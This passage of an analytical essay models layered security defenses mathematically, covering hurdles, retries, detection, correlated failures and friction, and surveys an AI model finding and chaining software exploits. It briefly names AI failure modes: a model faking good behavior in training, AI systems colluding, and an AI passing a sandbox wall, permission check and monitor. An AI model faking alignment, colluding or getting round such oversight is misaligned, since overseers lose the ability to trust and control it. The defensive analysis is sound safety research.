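| 1,000 | 97% |

If the price per try halves, a budget for 50 tries covers 100, and the attacker's chance of getting the five successes it needs rises about 24-fold. Those successes can come from any of the tries, and there are about 2.1 million ways to pick five tries out of 50 and about 75 million ways to pick five out of 100. The chance grows less than the number of ways because these possibilities overlap: if more than five tries succeed, they contain several sets of five.

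The same law appears in the study of disease. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (Webster, 2018) reviews models in which a cancer develops only after a cell has had several rare mutations. If m mutations are necessary, the chance that all of them have happened by time t grows roughly as t to the power m while that chance is small. With six mutations, the risk by age 60 would be 64 times the risk by age 30. For an attacker with five hurdles left, doubling the time or the number of tries can multiply the chance of success by up to about 32, if the attacker started with far too little time or far too few tries.

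Under a tight budget, raising p has nearly the same effect as adding tries. With 50 tries, raising p from 1% to 2% lifts the chance of success from 0.015% to 0.32%, almost exactly as much as doubling the number of tries does. The gain from extra tries is an exception to the rule that a lower price alone does not compound, and it depends on the attacker keeping progress after a failure. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, doubling the tries only doubles the number of chances at the same unlikely streak.

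When an attacker has a deadline, hurdles also protect better if the attacker has to pass them one after another than if they can work on them all at the same time. In the example, an attacker with time for 50 tries has a 0.015% chance because they can reach each hurdle only after passing the one before it. If they could work on all five at the same time, with 50 tries at each before the deadline, the chance would be about 1%.

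A price cut may not bring a proportional increase in tries. *Beyond Success Rate* also gave agents a defensive task, which was to investigate a recorded intrusion and answer questions about it. When the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, the agent used its tools only 11% more often, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. This result comes from one model on one defensive task, so it proves little about attackers.

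Defenders can also cap the number of tries. Under NIST's login rules, a service must disable a password or code device after at most 100 failed attempts in a row on the same account. NIST chose this limit with six-digit codes in mind. An attacker who guesses at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right code out of a million within 100 tries, even if guessing becomes a thousand times cheaper. Only better guesses, meaning a higher p, would improve those odds. For fingerprint and face checks, the limits are stricter, and the service must impose a pause of at least 30 seconds between tries after the first few failures. Such a cap removes c from the calculation, but it applies to each account separately, and an organization may have thousands.

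### Being noticed

Besides costing money, a failed try may expose the attacker, a risk left out so far. If the defender notices each visible action with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that k such actions all go unnoticed is (1 − d)ᵏ.

Even a small d makes a long intrusion likely to be noticed. At d = 2%, an intruder who takes 200 visible actions escapes notice 1.8% of the time. One who reaches the same goal in 50 actions escapes notice 36% of the time, 20 times as often, even though each action is just as easy to detect. AI agents that make fewer mistakes, or that take fewer actions than a person would (as METR found on its tasks), get this advantage without trying to hide.

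The calculation treats every action as equally visible, which is rarely true. Reading a file that an employee opens every day is unlikely to raise an alarm, while a burst of failed logins may raise one immediately. Taking fewer actions helps an attacker more when the omitted actions were conspicuous. Failed tries often are, so a higher p tends to remove the actions that would have drawn attention.

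### A race against the clock

Lohn's Delay model measures exposure in time instead of actions. The attacker spends time τ on each hurdle, and the defender notices intruders at a constant rate λ, so detection takes 1/λ on average. The attacker gets through one hurdle unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ), and through n hurdles with probability e^(−λτn). For a given n, this probability depends only on λτ, the attacker's time per hurdle divided by the defender's average time to detection.

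If the two times are equal, λτ is 1 and the attacker gets past each hurdle unnoticed 37% of the time. About 20 hurdles then keep the chance of a breach near 0.1% against a million attackers, and about 35 do so against a trillion. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the ratio stays the same, but attackers can fit more attempts into a year. In Lohn's example, the defender needs about 14 more hurdles to offset a millionfold speedup of this kind.

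The odds change if only the attackers speed up. With 20 hurdles, an attacker who is as fast as the defender gets through unnoticed about twice in a billion campaigns. An attacker twice as fast does so about once in 22,000. The defender could offset a doubling in the number of attackers with one extra hurdle, but would need 40 hurdles instead of 20 to offset a doubling in their speed. Because c includes both time and money, the effect of lowering it depends on which one falls. Halving the price of attacks increases the number of campaigns, whereas halving the time they take makes every hurdle easier to pass unnoticed.

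Published figures suggest that many defenders are far from a ratio of 1. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move on from the first system they entered, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident response business, Mandiant, gave the median time before anyone detected an intrusion as 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. At that ratio, an attacker would pass 20 hurdles unnoticed 97% of the time.

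This comparison is too harsh on defenders. The two figures come from different sets of incidents, one is an average and the other a median, and an intrusion that a company stops within minutes is unlikely to lead to a Mandiant investigation. But the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for Lohn's example with equal speeds to describe the typical victim. AI also did not create the gap. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to basic human and organizational failures.

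The assumption that the rate of detection is constant is also doubtful. Mandiant's median stay for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities was 122 days, far longer than for ordinary criminals. In the Delay model, a longer stay should expose these intruders more, but they may be much harder to notice at any given moment. Lohn points out that attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid triggering alerts, and that defenders can slow them down further by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. The attacker's speed matters most when the defender has some way of noticing either fast or slow intruders.

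In another version of the race in Lohn's 2019 paper, the defender keeps repairing hurdles while the attacker keeps breaking them. The number of broken hurdles levels off at the time the defender takes to find and repair one divided by the time the attacker takes to find and break one. If the defender takes ten days per hurdle and the attacker takes one, about ten hurdles are broken at any time, so a defender with more than ten is safe despite being ten times slower. If the attacker's time falls to an hour per hurdle, the defender needs more than 240 hurdles.

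In this version, the number of hurdles needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so a thousand attackers require a thousand times as many hurdles as one. The Blockade model's reassuring result no longer holds because this model counts all broken hurdles together, as if every attacker could use a gap that any one of them had opened. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organizations that face many threats.

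### Attackers who learn until someone notices

The 2026 paper combines hurdles, retries and detection in one model. Each attacker keeps their progress, so a hurdle once passed stays passed, until the defender notices the campaign. The defender then removes the attacker and repairs every hurdle. In the extreme case, a hurdle stops only the first probe, and the attacker needs just two tries for each. More generally, an attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before passing a hurdle, and n(1 − p)/p times before passing all n. (This is slightly less than n/p, which also counts the n successful tries.) Lohn puts the chance that a campaign gets through unnoticed at

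(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

Lohn's worked example has 15 hurdles. Each try has a 5% chance of success (p), and each failure has a 5% chance of being detected (d). An attacker fails 285 times on average before clearing all 15 hurdles, and the chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is about 4.5 in ten million. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 5%. Doubling the number of hurdles, d or the average number of tries per hurdle would lower that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers would only double it.

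The formula is just as sensitive in the other direction. If p rises from 5% to 10%, the average number of failures drops from 285 to 135, and a campaign's chance of staying unnoticed rises from 4.5 in ten million to one in a thousand. Among 100,000 attackers, about 100 would now get through the same defenses that would probably have stopped all of them when p was 5%.

These figures need a correction because the formula uses the average number of failures as an exponent, but the number varies between attackers. Those who fail less often before passing the hurdles are far more likely to stay unnoticed, and they make up most of the successes. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker passes each hurdle before being noticed with probability p/(p + d − pd), which is 51% when p and d are both 5%. The chance of passing all 15 hurdles unnoticed is then about 4.5 in 100,000, a hundred times the formula's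 result. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 99%.

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Each additional hurdle still cuts the risk nearly in half, so the defender can get back below 5% with 22 hurdles instead of 15. The risk is also still sensitive to p, though less so. Raising p to 10% makes one campaign's success 85 times as likely, compared with about 2,200 times under the uncorrected formula, and the defender then needs 39 hurdles.

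Detection matters so much to the argument about cheaper steps because without it, an attacker who keeps their progress always gets through eventually, and more hurdles only add to the number of tries needed. With detection, an attacker who is caught before clearing a hurdle loses all their progress, so the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply again. If d is much larger than p, doubling p multiplies the chance of success by nearly 2ⁿ. The defense is strong in that case, but it is also the kind that weakens fastest as attackers improve.

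Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn because defenders might be listening. That may well be true of rival criminals, but agents working for one operator have no such reason to keep their progress to themselves. The model also favors attackers by ignoring that a password change or software fix prompted by one intruder shuts out others who relied on the same gap.

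Lohn also assumes that after discovering an attack, the defender can identify every broken hurdle from the logs and repairs them all. Kutscher describes malware on network devices that routinely survives standard clean-ups and restarts. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep their logs for only 90. A defender in this position may notice the intruder and still not know which hurdles to repair. The attacker then keeps some progress after detection and does not start the next campaign from zero.

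### How each case responds

The table compares the effects of doubling p and halving c. It assumes that the attacker's total spending stays the same and that halving c doubles the number of independent tries. Where the table gives a chance of success, it also assumes that a breach is still unlikely.

| Case | Effect of doubling p | Effect of halving c |
|---|---|---|
| One run per attacker; 5 hurdles, p = 10% | Chance of a breach × 32 | Chance of a breach × 2 |
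| Starting over after each failure; 5 hurdles, p = 10% | Expected cost ÷ 28 | Expected cost ÷ 2 |
| Kept progress, no limit on tries | Expected cost ÷ 2 | Expected cost ÷ 2 |
| Kept progress, money for 50 tries; 5 hurdles, p = 1% | Chance of success × 22 | Chance of success × 24 |
| Kept progress, defender allows 50 tries; 5 hurdles, p = 1% | Chance of success × 22 | No effect |
| Kept progress until noticed; 15 hurdles, p = d = 5% (corrected for luck) | Chance of success per campaign × 85 | Twice as many campaigns, so chance of a breach × 2 |
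| Delay; 20 hurdles, attacker and defender equally fast | Not part of the model | Half the money: chance of a breach × 2. Half the time: chance of success per campaign × 22,000 |

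## Whether the hurdles are independent

Most of the calculations so far multiply the chances of passing separate hurdles, which is correct only if the hurdles are independent (Premise 2). Engineers have tested the same premise since the 1970s, first for safety equipment in nuclear plants and then for software, and have usually found it to be false.

### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail because of a shared cause. Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example in a lecture on dependent failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a more ordinary case. Two sensors monitor for dangerous pressure, and either can raise the alarm alone. Neither responds if solids plug the tap they share or if someone miscalibrates both.

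Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause (the solids) from the coupling factor, whatever exposes several parts to that cause (the shared tap). Other coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures or location. Computer defenses have them too, for example when several barriers in a sandbox rely on one service.

K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of such failures in 1975. Its beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every part at once. If an attacker passes each of n hurdles with probability p, the chance of passing all of them is then approximately

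((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp.

The first term covers separate failures and the second covers shared ones. With three hurdles, p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.07% and the second is 1%. The attacker's chance is therefore about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if the hurdles were independent. Adding hurdles barely lowers this chance, because the second term does not depend on n. With five hurdles it is still 1%, a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 it would be if they were independent.

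Shared failures also reduce the compounding. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes an attacker only about twice as likely to pass these five hurdles, compared with 32 times if the hurdles were independent. A defense with a large β is already weak, and an attacker's chance of getting through it rises roughly in proportion to p.

Engineers often estimate β with checklists. One in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and another, from 1987, can give values from 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. The scores in both checklists rest on expert judgment about industrial equipment, so they don't help estimate β for a password check and a monitor.

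A successful test of the remaining layers doesn't prove independence either. According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), when one of several redundant machines fails, plant operators often test the others, find that they work, and argue that the failure was isolated. The NRC doesn't accept this argument, because the underlying cause may be organizational, such as poor maintenance, and may affect the other machines later. A company whose firewall fails because nobody installed an update has similar reason to worry about everything else the same team maintains.

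### Failing together without a shared part

Removing every shared part would not make layers independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why in the case of N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs for the same job, and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes.

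Eckhardt and Lee let the difficulty of the job vary. For safeguards, let x be the chance that a safeguard fails in a given situation. Two safeguards built without any contact between their builders both fail in that situation with probability x². The chance that both fail in a randomly chosen situation is the average of x² over all situations, and a standard identity gives

E[x²] = (E[x])² + Var(x),

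where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much x differs between situations. Independence would give only the first term. Since a variance cannot be negative, the safeguards fail together at least as often as independence implies. The two figures agree only if x is the same in practically every situation, so that no situation is harder than another.

Suppose safeguards fail 5% of the time in nine situations out of ten and 55% of the time in the tenth. Each fails 10% of the time on average, so three independent safeguards would all fail 0.1% of the time. But these three all fail about 1.7% of the time, almost always in the tenth situation. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop slightly less than half of the attacks that get past the first three, instead of the 90% its average failure rate suggests.

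The result assumes that the same situations are hard for every safeguard. If two safeguards have different weaknesses, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. When it is negative, each safeguard tends to work where the other fails, so both fail together less often than independent safeguards would. Building the safeguards separately does not guarantee this, so the builders have to choose ones with different weaknesses.

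### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

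The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. The statistical test rejected independence, with a result 100 standard deviations from the expected value.

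The common faults that the researchers analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the pattern. One Virginia program failed in 323 of the million cases. A California program that failed 936 times in total failed in all 323 of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same case.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes came from difficulties in the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes, so hiring better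 programmers might not have prevented them.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual methods and classroom programmers. They argued that a rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

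Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. In their own data, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested independence. A later experiment led by NASA tested independence with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reached this conclusion.

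The reply is convincing on independence, but the same data show that layering still helps. A single program in the 1986 experiment failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a vote among three failed on 0.004%, a reduction of about 17-fold. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold, to around one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini came to a similar view in their 2001 review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They concluded that diverse programs bring some gain, that experts disagree about how much, and that the assumption of independence is untenable.

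Testing may not show how much dependence remains. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because joint failures would be too rare to count in any test of practical length. Ordinary debugging may also leave in place the faults that cause joint failures. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find such faults, and suggest that the people who write tests overlook the same things as the people who write programs.

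Cost was the other main objection to N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have returned to the idea now that language models write programs cheaply. Extra versions are useful only if they fail differently, and versions written by one model could easily share more misunderstandings than those written by 27 students. The savings might pay for using several models, though.

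### Which alignment techniques fail together

AI developers face the same question about alignment techniques, the methods they use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing.

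Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. A variant, RLAIF, uses ratings from another AI model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model. Two further techniques require more change or work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai's judgments on these five are as follows:

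| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe | At risk |
| AI systems collude | Safe | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
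| Training on a narrow bad task corrupts behavior in general | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who uses all three gets much less protection than three independent layers would give. Each of these shared weaknesses acts like one of Eckhardt and Lee's hard situations. For instance, if a model has learned to fake good behavior, all three techniques become less reliable at once.

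Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Dung and Mai conclude that together they would prevent almost all the failure modes, if developers can combine them. The main exception is the failure mode in the last row, which affects every technique compared except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. Scientist AI and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, have fewer weaknesses overall, but Dung and Mai expect both to be too costly for competing companies.

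The comparison is exploratory and based on argument rather than measurement. If two techniques are both rated "at risk" under some condition, that does not show how likely the condition is or how often both would fail under it. The comparison can still guide research. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique is often worth more than a better one if its failures overlap less with those of existing techniques. For example, if a developer has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail, while adding an independent one that fails 30% of the time leaves a 3% risk.

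### When the attacker can choose

Knight and Leveson's experiment used random test cases. An attacker can instead search for cases that cause failures, which can raise the chance of getting past every hurdle even when the hurdles stay the same.

The three safeguards each fail 5% of the time in most situations and 55% of the time in one situation out of ten. A random attack gets past all three about 1.7% of the time, but an attacker who recognizes the hard situations and attacks only in those succeeds 17% of the time. The gap can be even larger when the hard situations are rarer. If each safeguard failed 10% of the time almost everywhere and 55% of the time in one situation out of 10,000, the three together would stop 99.9% of random attacks. An attacker who found the exception would still get through 17% of the time.

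An attacker has to spend time and money on tries to find the exception. A lower price per try can therefore raise the success chance of later attacks, even if the attacker has become no more skilled, although the argument about cheaper steps treats price and success chance as separate. Detection limits this search, as it limits other repeated tries, unless the attacker can search on a private copy of the defenses.

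The attacker can also choose among routes, so the easiest one matters most. With a 10% chance at each hurdle, a route with two independent hurdles works 1,000 times as often as one with five, and adding a sixth hurdle to the longer route would give almost no extra protection. A long route can also have a shortcut. If a forgotten maintenance account lets an intruder skip three of the five hurdles, only the other two protect the system. Someone is more likely to find the shortcut when exploring takes little effort.

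One general skill may also help against every hurdle. An AI model that gets better at reading code, planning and correcting its mistakes could get better at passing a sandbox wall, a permission check and a monitor. If its chance of passing each rises from 10% to 20%, its chance of passing all three rises eightfold. This can happen even when the hurdles share no flaw and are independent of one another for an attacker of any given skill.

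Shared flaws therefore weaken the argument, while shared skill strengthens it. If the hurdles share a flaw, they offer less protection from the start, which leaves less for compounding gains to erode. Shared skill supports the word "every" in Premise 3, because one advance improves the odds at all the steps, and those gains multiply. A defender can limit the effect of shared skill by choosing hurdles that test different things. Better coding does not help an AI guess a random number, and may do little to help it persuade a careful person to approve an unusual request.

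Average pass rates can also mislead when attackers differ in skill. If nine attackers in ten pass each hurdle 5% of the time and the tenth passes 55% of the time, the average is 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes three hurdles is 1.7%, not the 0.1% found by multiplying the average three times. Nearly all of the successful attacks come from the skilled tenth, so tests against typical attackers would give a defender little warning of them.

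### One strong layer or many weak ones

These problems lead OscarD to argue that one very secure layer can be better than many weaker ones, since a capable attacker may get past them all. A reader, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to a row of six children in front of a tank. A defender with a limited budget should perhaps spend most of it on one layer strong enough to stop a capable attacker. More layers also make a system harder to understand. Their interactions may create new openings, and mistakes in the argument that the system is safe become harder to spot.

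OscarD also gives three reasons for layering defenses. Adding effort to any one defense usually brings diminishing returns, different defenses can use people with different skills, and nobody can be sure that a supposedly secure layer has no unknown flaw.

Another reader, zeshen, objected that nobody in safety engineering treats layering as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. Zeshen argued that even a barrier that looks excellent may fail, so there should be another behind it, but that adding a second barrier never justifies weakening either one. OscarD replied that resources are limited, so a defender still has to decide whether to strengthen a few layers or spread those resources across more.

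Suppose the same budget buys either one strong layer that fails 0.1% of the time or three weak layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the weak layers are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, so the two options are equally good. If a tenth of their failures are shared, they fail together 1.1% of the time, and the strong layer is about ten times better. But if there is also a 2% chance that the strong layer has an unnoticed flaw that lets every attacker through, its overall failure rate is about 2.1%, and the three weak layers are better. Adding an independent second barrier that stops 90% of attacks would reduce the strong layer's 2.1% to about 0.2%.

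So zeshen is right about a second barrier that doesn't weaken the first, and OscarD is right that such barriers are rare. If the two fail independently, a second barrier that stops 90% of attacks is worth having unless building it makes the first fail more than ten times as often. Losing funding probably wouldn't weaken the first barrier that much. A badly designed second barrier could, by opening a way round the first, and Knight and Leveson likewise warn that redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding parts that may fail.

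To show that a superintelligent AI system is safe, OscarD would prefer one strong, simple argument over several vague ones, because people could check every step. OscarD concedes that such arguments are hard to find, and that even one that seems to show a very low risk may contain an error in its method.

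## Protection by effort and protection by hard barriers

Premise 3 of the argument about cheap steps is that AI progress makes every step cheaper or more likely to succeed. How true this is depends on the kind of protection the attacker faces. Friction protects by making an attack slow, tedious or expensive. A hard barrier is one that more effort of the same kind does not overcome, unless the barrier has a flaw. Confusing code is friction, because a patient reader will eventually understand it. A missing network connection is a hard barrier to an intruder who can only send messages, however many they send.

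### The work factor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles and adds two from physical security. One of those two is the work factor, the effort needed to get round a protection, which a designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password. There are 456,976 such passwords, which may be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal. A computer that tests a million passwords a second gets through the same set in less than half a second, because the effort per try (c) is much lower.

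According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor applied only "imperfectly" to computers. Many protections can't be broken by systematic trial, so the attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the program, and nobody had reliable estimates of how long that would take. By 1975 testers had attacked a large number of general-purpose systems, and Saltzer and Schroeder reported that every one had mistakes that let users reach information without permission.

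A large enough work factor is in practice a hard barrier. In principle, an attacker can break good encryption by trying every key. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tests a trillion keys a second would need about 5 billion billion years on average. Even if AI made each guess a million times cheaper, the search would still cost as much as running that computer for 5 trillion years. A limit on tries, such as NIST's cap of 100 failed logins in a row, can also act as a hard barrier, even when the secret is much shorter.

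### Friction on purpose

Some defenders add friction deliberately. Behavioral economists use "sludge" for the paperwork and delays that discourage people from getting what they want. Most computer defenses aim to shut attackers out as fast as possible. *Sludge for Good* (2022), by Josiah Dykstra, Kelly Shortridge and colleagues, proposes adding defenses that use up as much of the attackers' time and resources as possible while doing little harm to the defender. These defenses include both deception and ordinary design features. The approach suits organizations that expect some intruders to get in anyway.

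Sludge works best when the attacker's time is expensive. A person who has to read 10,000 worthless files loses weeks and may give up. An AI agent can read them in parallel, and its operator pays only for the computing. But an enforced pause or a wait for a colleague's approval lasts as long for an AI agent as for a person.

Friction can also expose an attacker, since each extra visible action gives the defender another chance to notice the attack, even if the action takes no effort. A decoy file that no employee has a reason to open may therefore be more useful as an alarm than as a way to waste the attacker's time.

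### Layers in the Linux kernel

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on friction and AI in Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They describe a month of tests in which the model searched real software for unknown flaws and tried to exploit them. They conclude that some layers of defense should be reassessed because those layers make an attack tedious rather than impossible, and a model run at large scale gets through tedious work quickly. They write that protections that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", but that hard barriers remain important.

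Their results on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, support both halves of that conclusion. The model found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network. But after several thousand scans of the code, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses.

The model did much better at local attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine tries to take full control of it. A single flaw usually permits just one forbidden action, which is of little use while the other defenses hold, so layering raises the number of flaws an attacker needs. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two, three and sometimes four flaws into a working attack.

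The failure of the remote attacks is evidence that layering helps, though it is hard to say how strong. The several thousand scans were searches for flaws, and the researchers did not report how often the model went on to attempt a remote attack. Thousands of runs by one model are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts. The result is from April, and by June METR was testing a successor, Mythos 5.

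The local attacks also show what a hard barrier contributes to a chain. Carlini and colleagues name two protections as hard barriers. One of them places the kernel's code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory does not know what they are altering. In one example from Carlini and colleagues, the model used a separate flaw to get past this protection. More attempts at altering memory would not have helped, which fits the definition of a hard barrier. Because the model had to find one more flaw, the amount of protection the barrier gives depends on how hard flaws are to find and use.

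Both have become easier. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. The success chance per try (p) rose even though Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The researchers attribute the rise to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which can raise p at many hurdles at once.

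The tests also showed how much it costs to search for mistakes, which Saltzer and Schroeder could not estimate. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine running the system. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the cost of finding such a flaw is closer to $20,000 than to $50.

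Hard barriers also protect only the places they cover. In FreeBSD, a third operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that gave an outsider full control of certain servers. Several standard protections happened not to apply to that part of the code. The attack also required a value with more than four billion possibilities, but the model found a way to work it out in a few guesses. A designer who assumed a work factor of four billion guesses would have greatly overestimated it, because the work factor is the effort required by the easiest attack, which may not involve guessing at all.

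### The step that stays expensive

Suppose an attack takes ten steps that cost $1,000 each, for a total of $10,000. AI then cuts the cost of nine steps to $10 each but doesn't change the tenth. The total falls to $1,090, of which the tenth step accounts for 92%. That step is now the bottleneck, and the attack would still cost $1,000 even if the other nine became free.

A ninefold fall in price is still large, and a bottleneck does not always limit the fall that much or last for long. Suppose the tenth step succeeds only once in ten tries while the others always succeed. If the attacker keeps their progress after a failure, the expected cost falls from $19,000 to $10,090, because most of the money was already going on attempts at the tenth step, whose price has not changed. If each failure sends the attacker back to the start, the expected cost falls from $100,000 to $10,900. Making attackers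 start over used to add $81,000 to the expected cost and now adds $810, so resets lose most of their value when the work they force an attacker to repeat becomes cheap.

The attacker may also avoid the bottleneck, so bottlenecks protect a system only if every affordable route passes through one. Suppose another route to the same goal has 30 steps that used to cost $1,000 each. At $30,000, it was three times as expensive as the ten-step route, and a defender could reasonably have ignored it. If AI cuts the cost of all 30 steps to $10 each, the long route costs $300 and becomes the cheaper of the two.

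*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a systematic way to look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. It divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage. For each stage, researchers assess how much time, labor and specialist knowledge it has traditionally required, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They can then test how much easier a model makes the stages where attackers usually struggle. The framework applies this method to a set of typical attacks, which the researchers chose by drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

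Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the effort needed for stages that used to keep out less skilled attackers. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was weak by current standards. It solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection and other operational security, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. Those results suggested that writing exploits would remain difficult. About a year later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. The two groups used different tests, but defenders who relied in 2025 on exploits being hard to write could not have relied on that for long.

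The framework also combines the cost reductions at different stages into one score, possibly as an average weighted by how common or critical each stage is. Such a score could be misleading if it doesn't account for how much each stage costs. Suppose an attack has nine stages that cost $100 each and a tenth that costs $9,100. If the first nine become 99% cheaper, the stages are 89% cheaper on average, but the whole attack is only 9% cheaper.

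The same calculation helps defenders choose safeguards, which Rodriguez and colleagues treat as ways of imposing costs on the attacker. In the ten-step example, the attack costs $1,090 after the price cut. A new safeguard that adds $1,000 of cost that AI doesn't reduce nearly doubles the total, wherever in the sequence the defender puts it. A safeguard that adds $1,000 of human work raises the total by only about 1% if a model can do that work for $10.

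### When an attack begins to pay

A profit-seeking criminal has a reason to attack when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. An attack that costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in ten pays only if the target is worth more than $100,000 to the attacker. If the cost falls by 20%, to $8,000, targets worth between $80,000 and $100,000 also become profitable.

The number of targets that become worth attacking depends on how target values are distributed. If 20 companies in a region are worth more than $100,000 to the attacker and another 200 are worth between $80,000 and $100,000, the 20% price cut raises the number of worthwhile targets from 20 to 220. If the values are more spread out, so that halving any threshold doubles the number of targets above it, the same price cut adds only 25%. A small fall in price therefore causes a sudden wave of attacks only if many targets, or many attackers,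 were already close to the threshold.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than 100 companies predicted a wave of attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure as AI makes sophisticated methods cheaper and easier to obtain. The companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare. Many of these places may never have been well defended, and may have been safe mainly because few people with the necessary skill found them worth the effort. The letter is a forecast, though, and several signatories sell AI models or security services.

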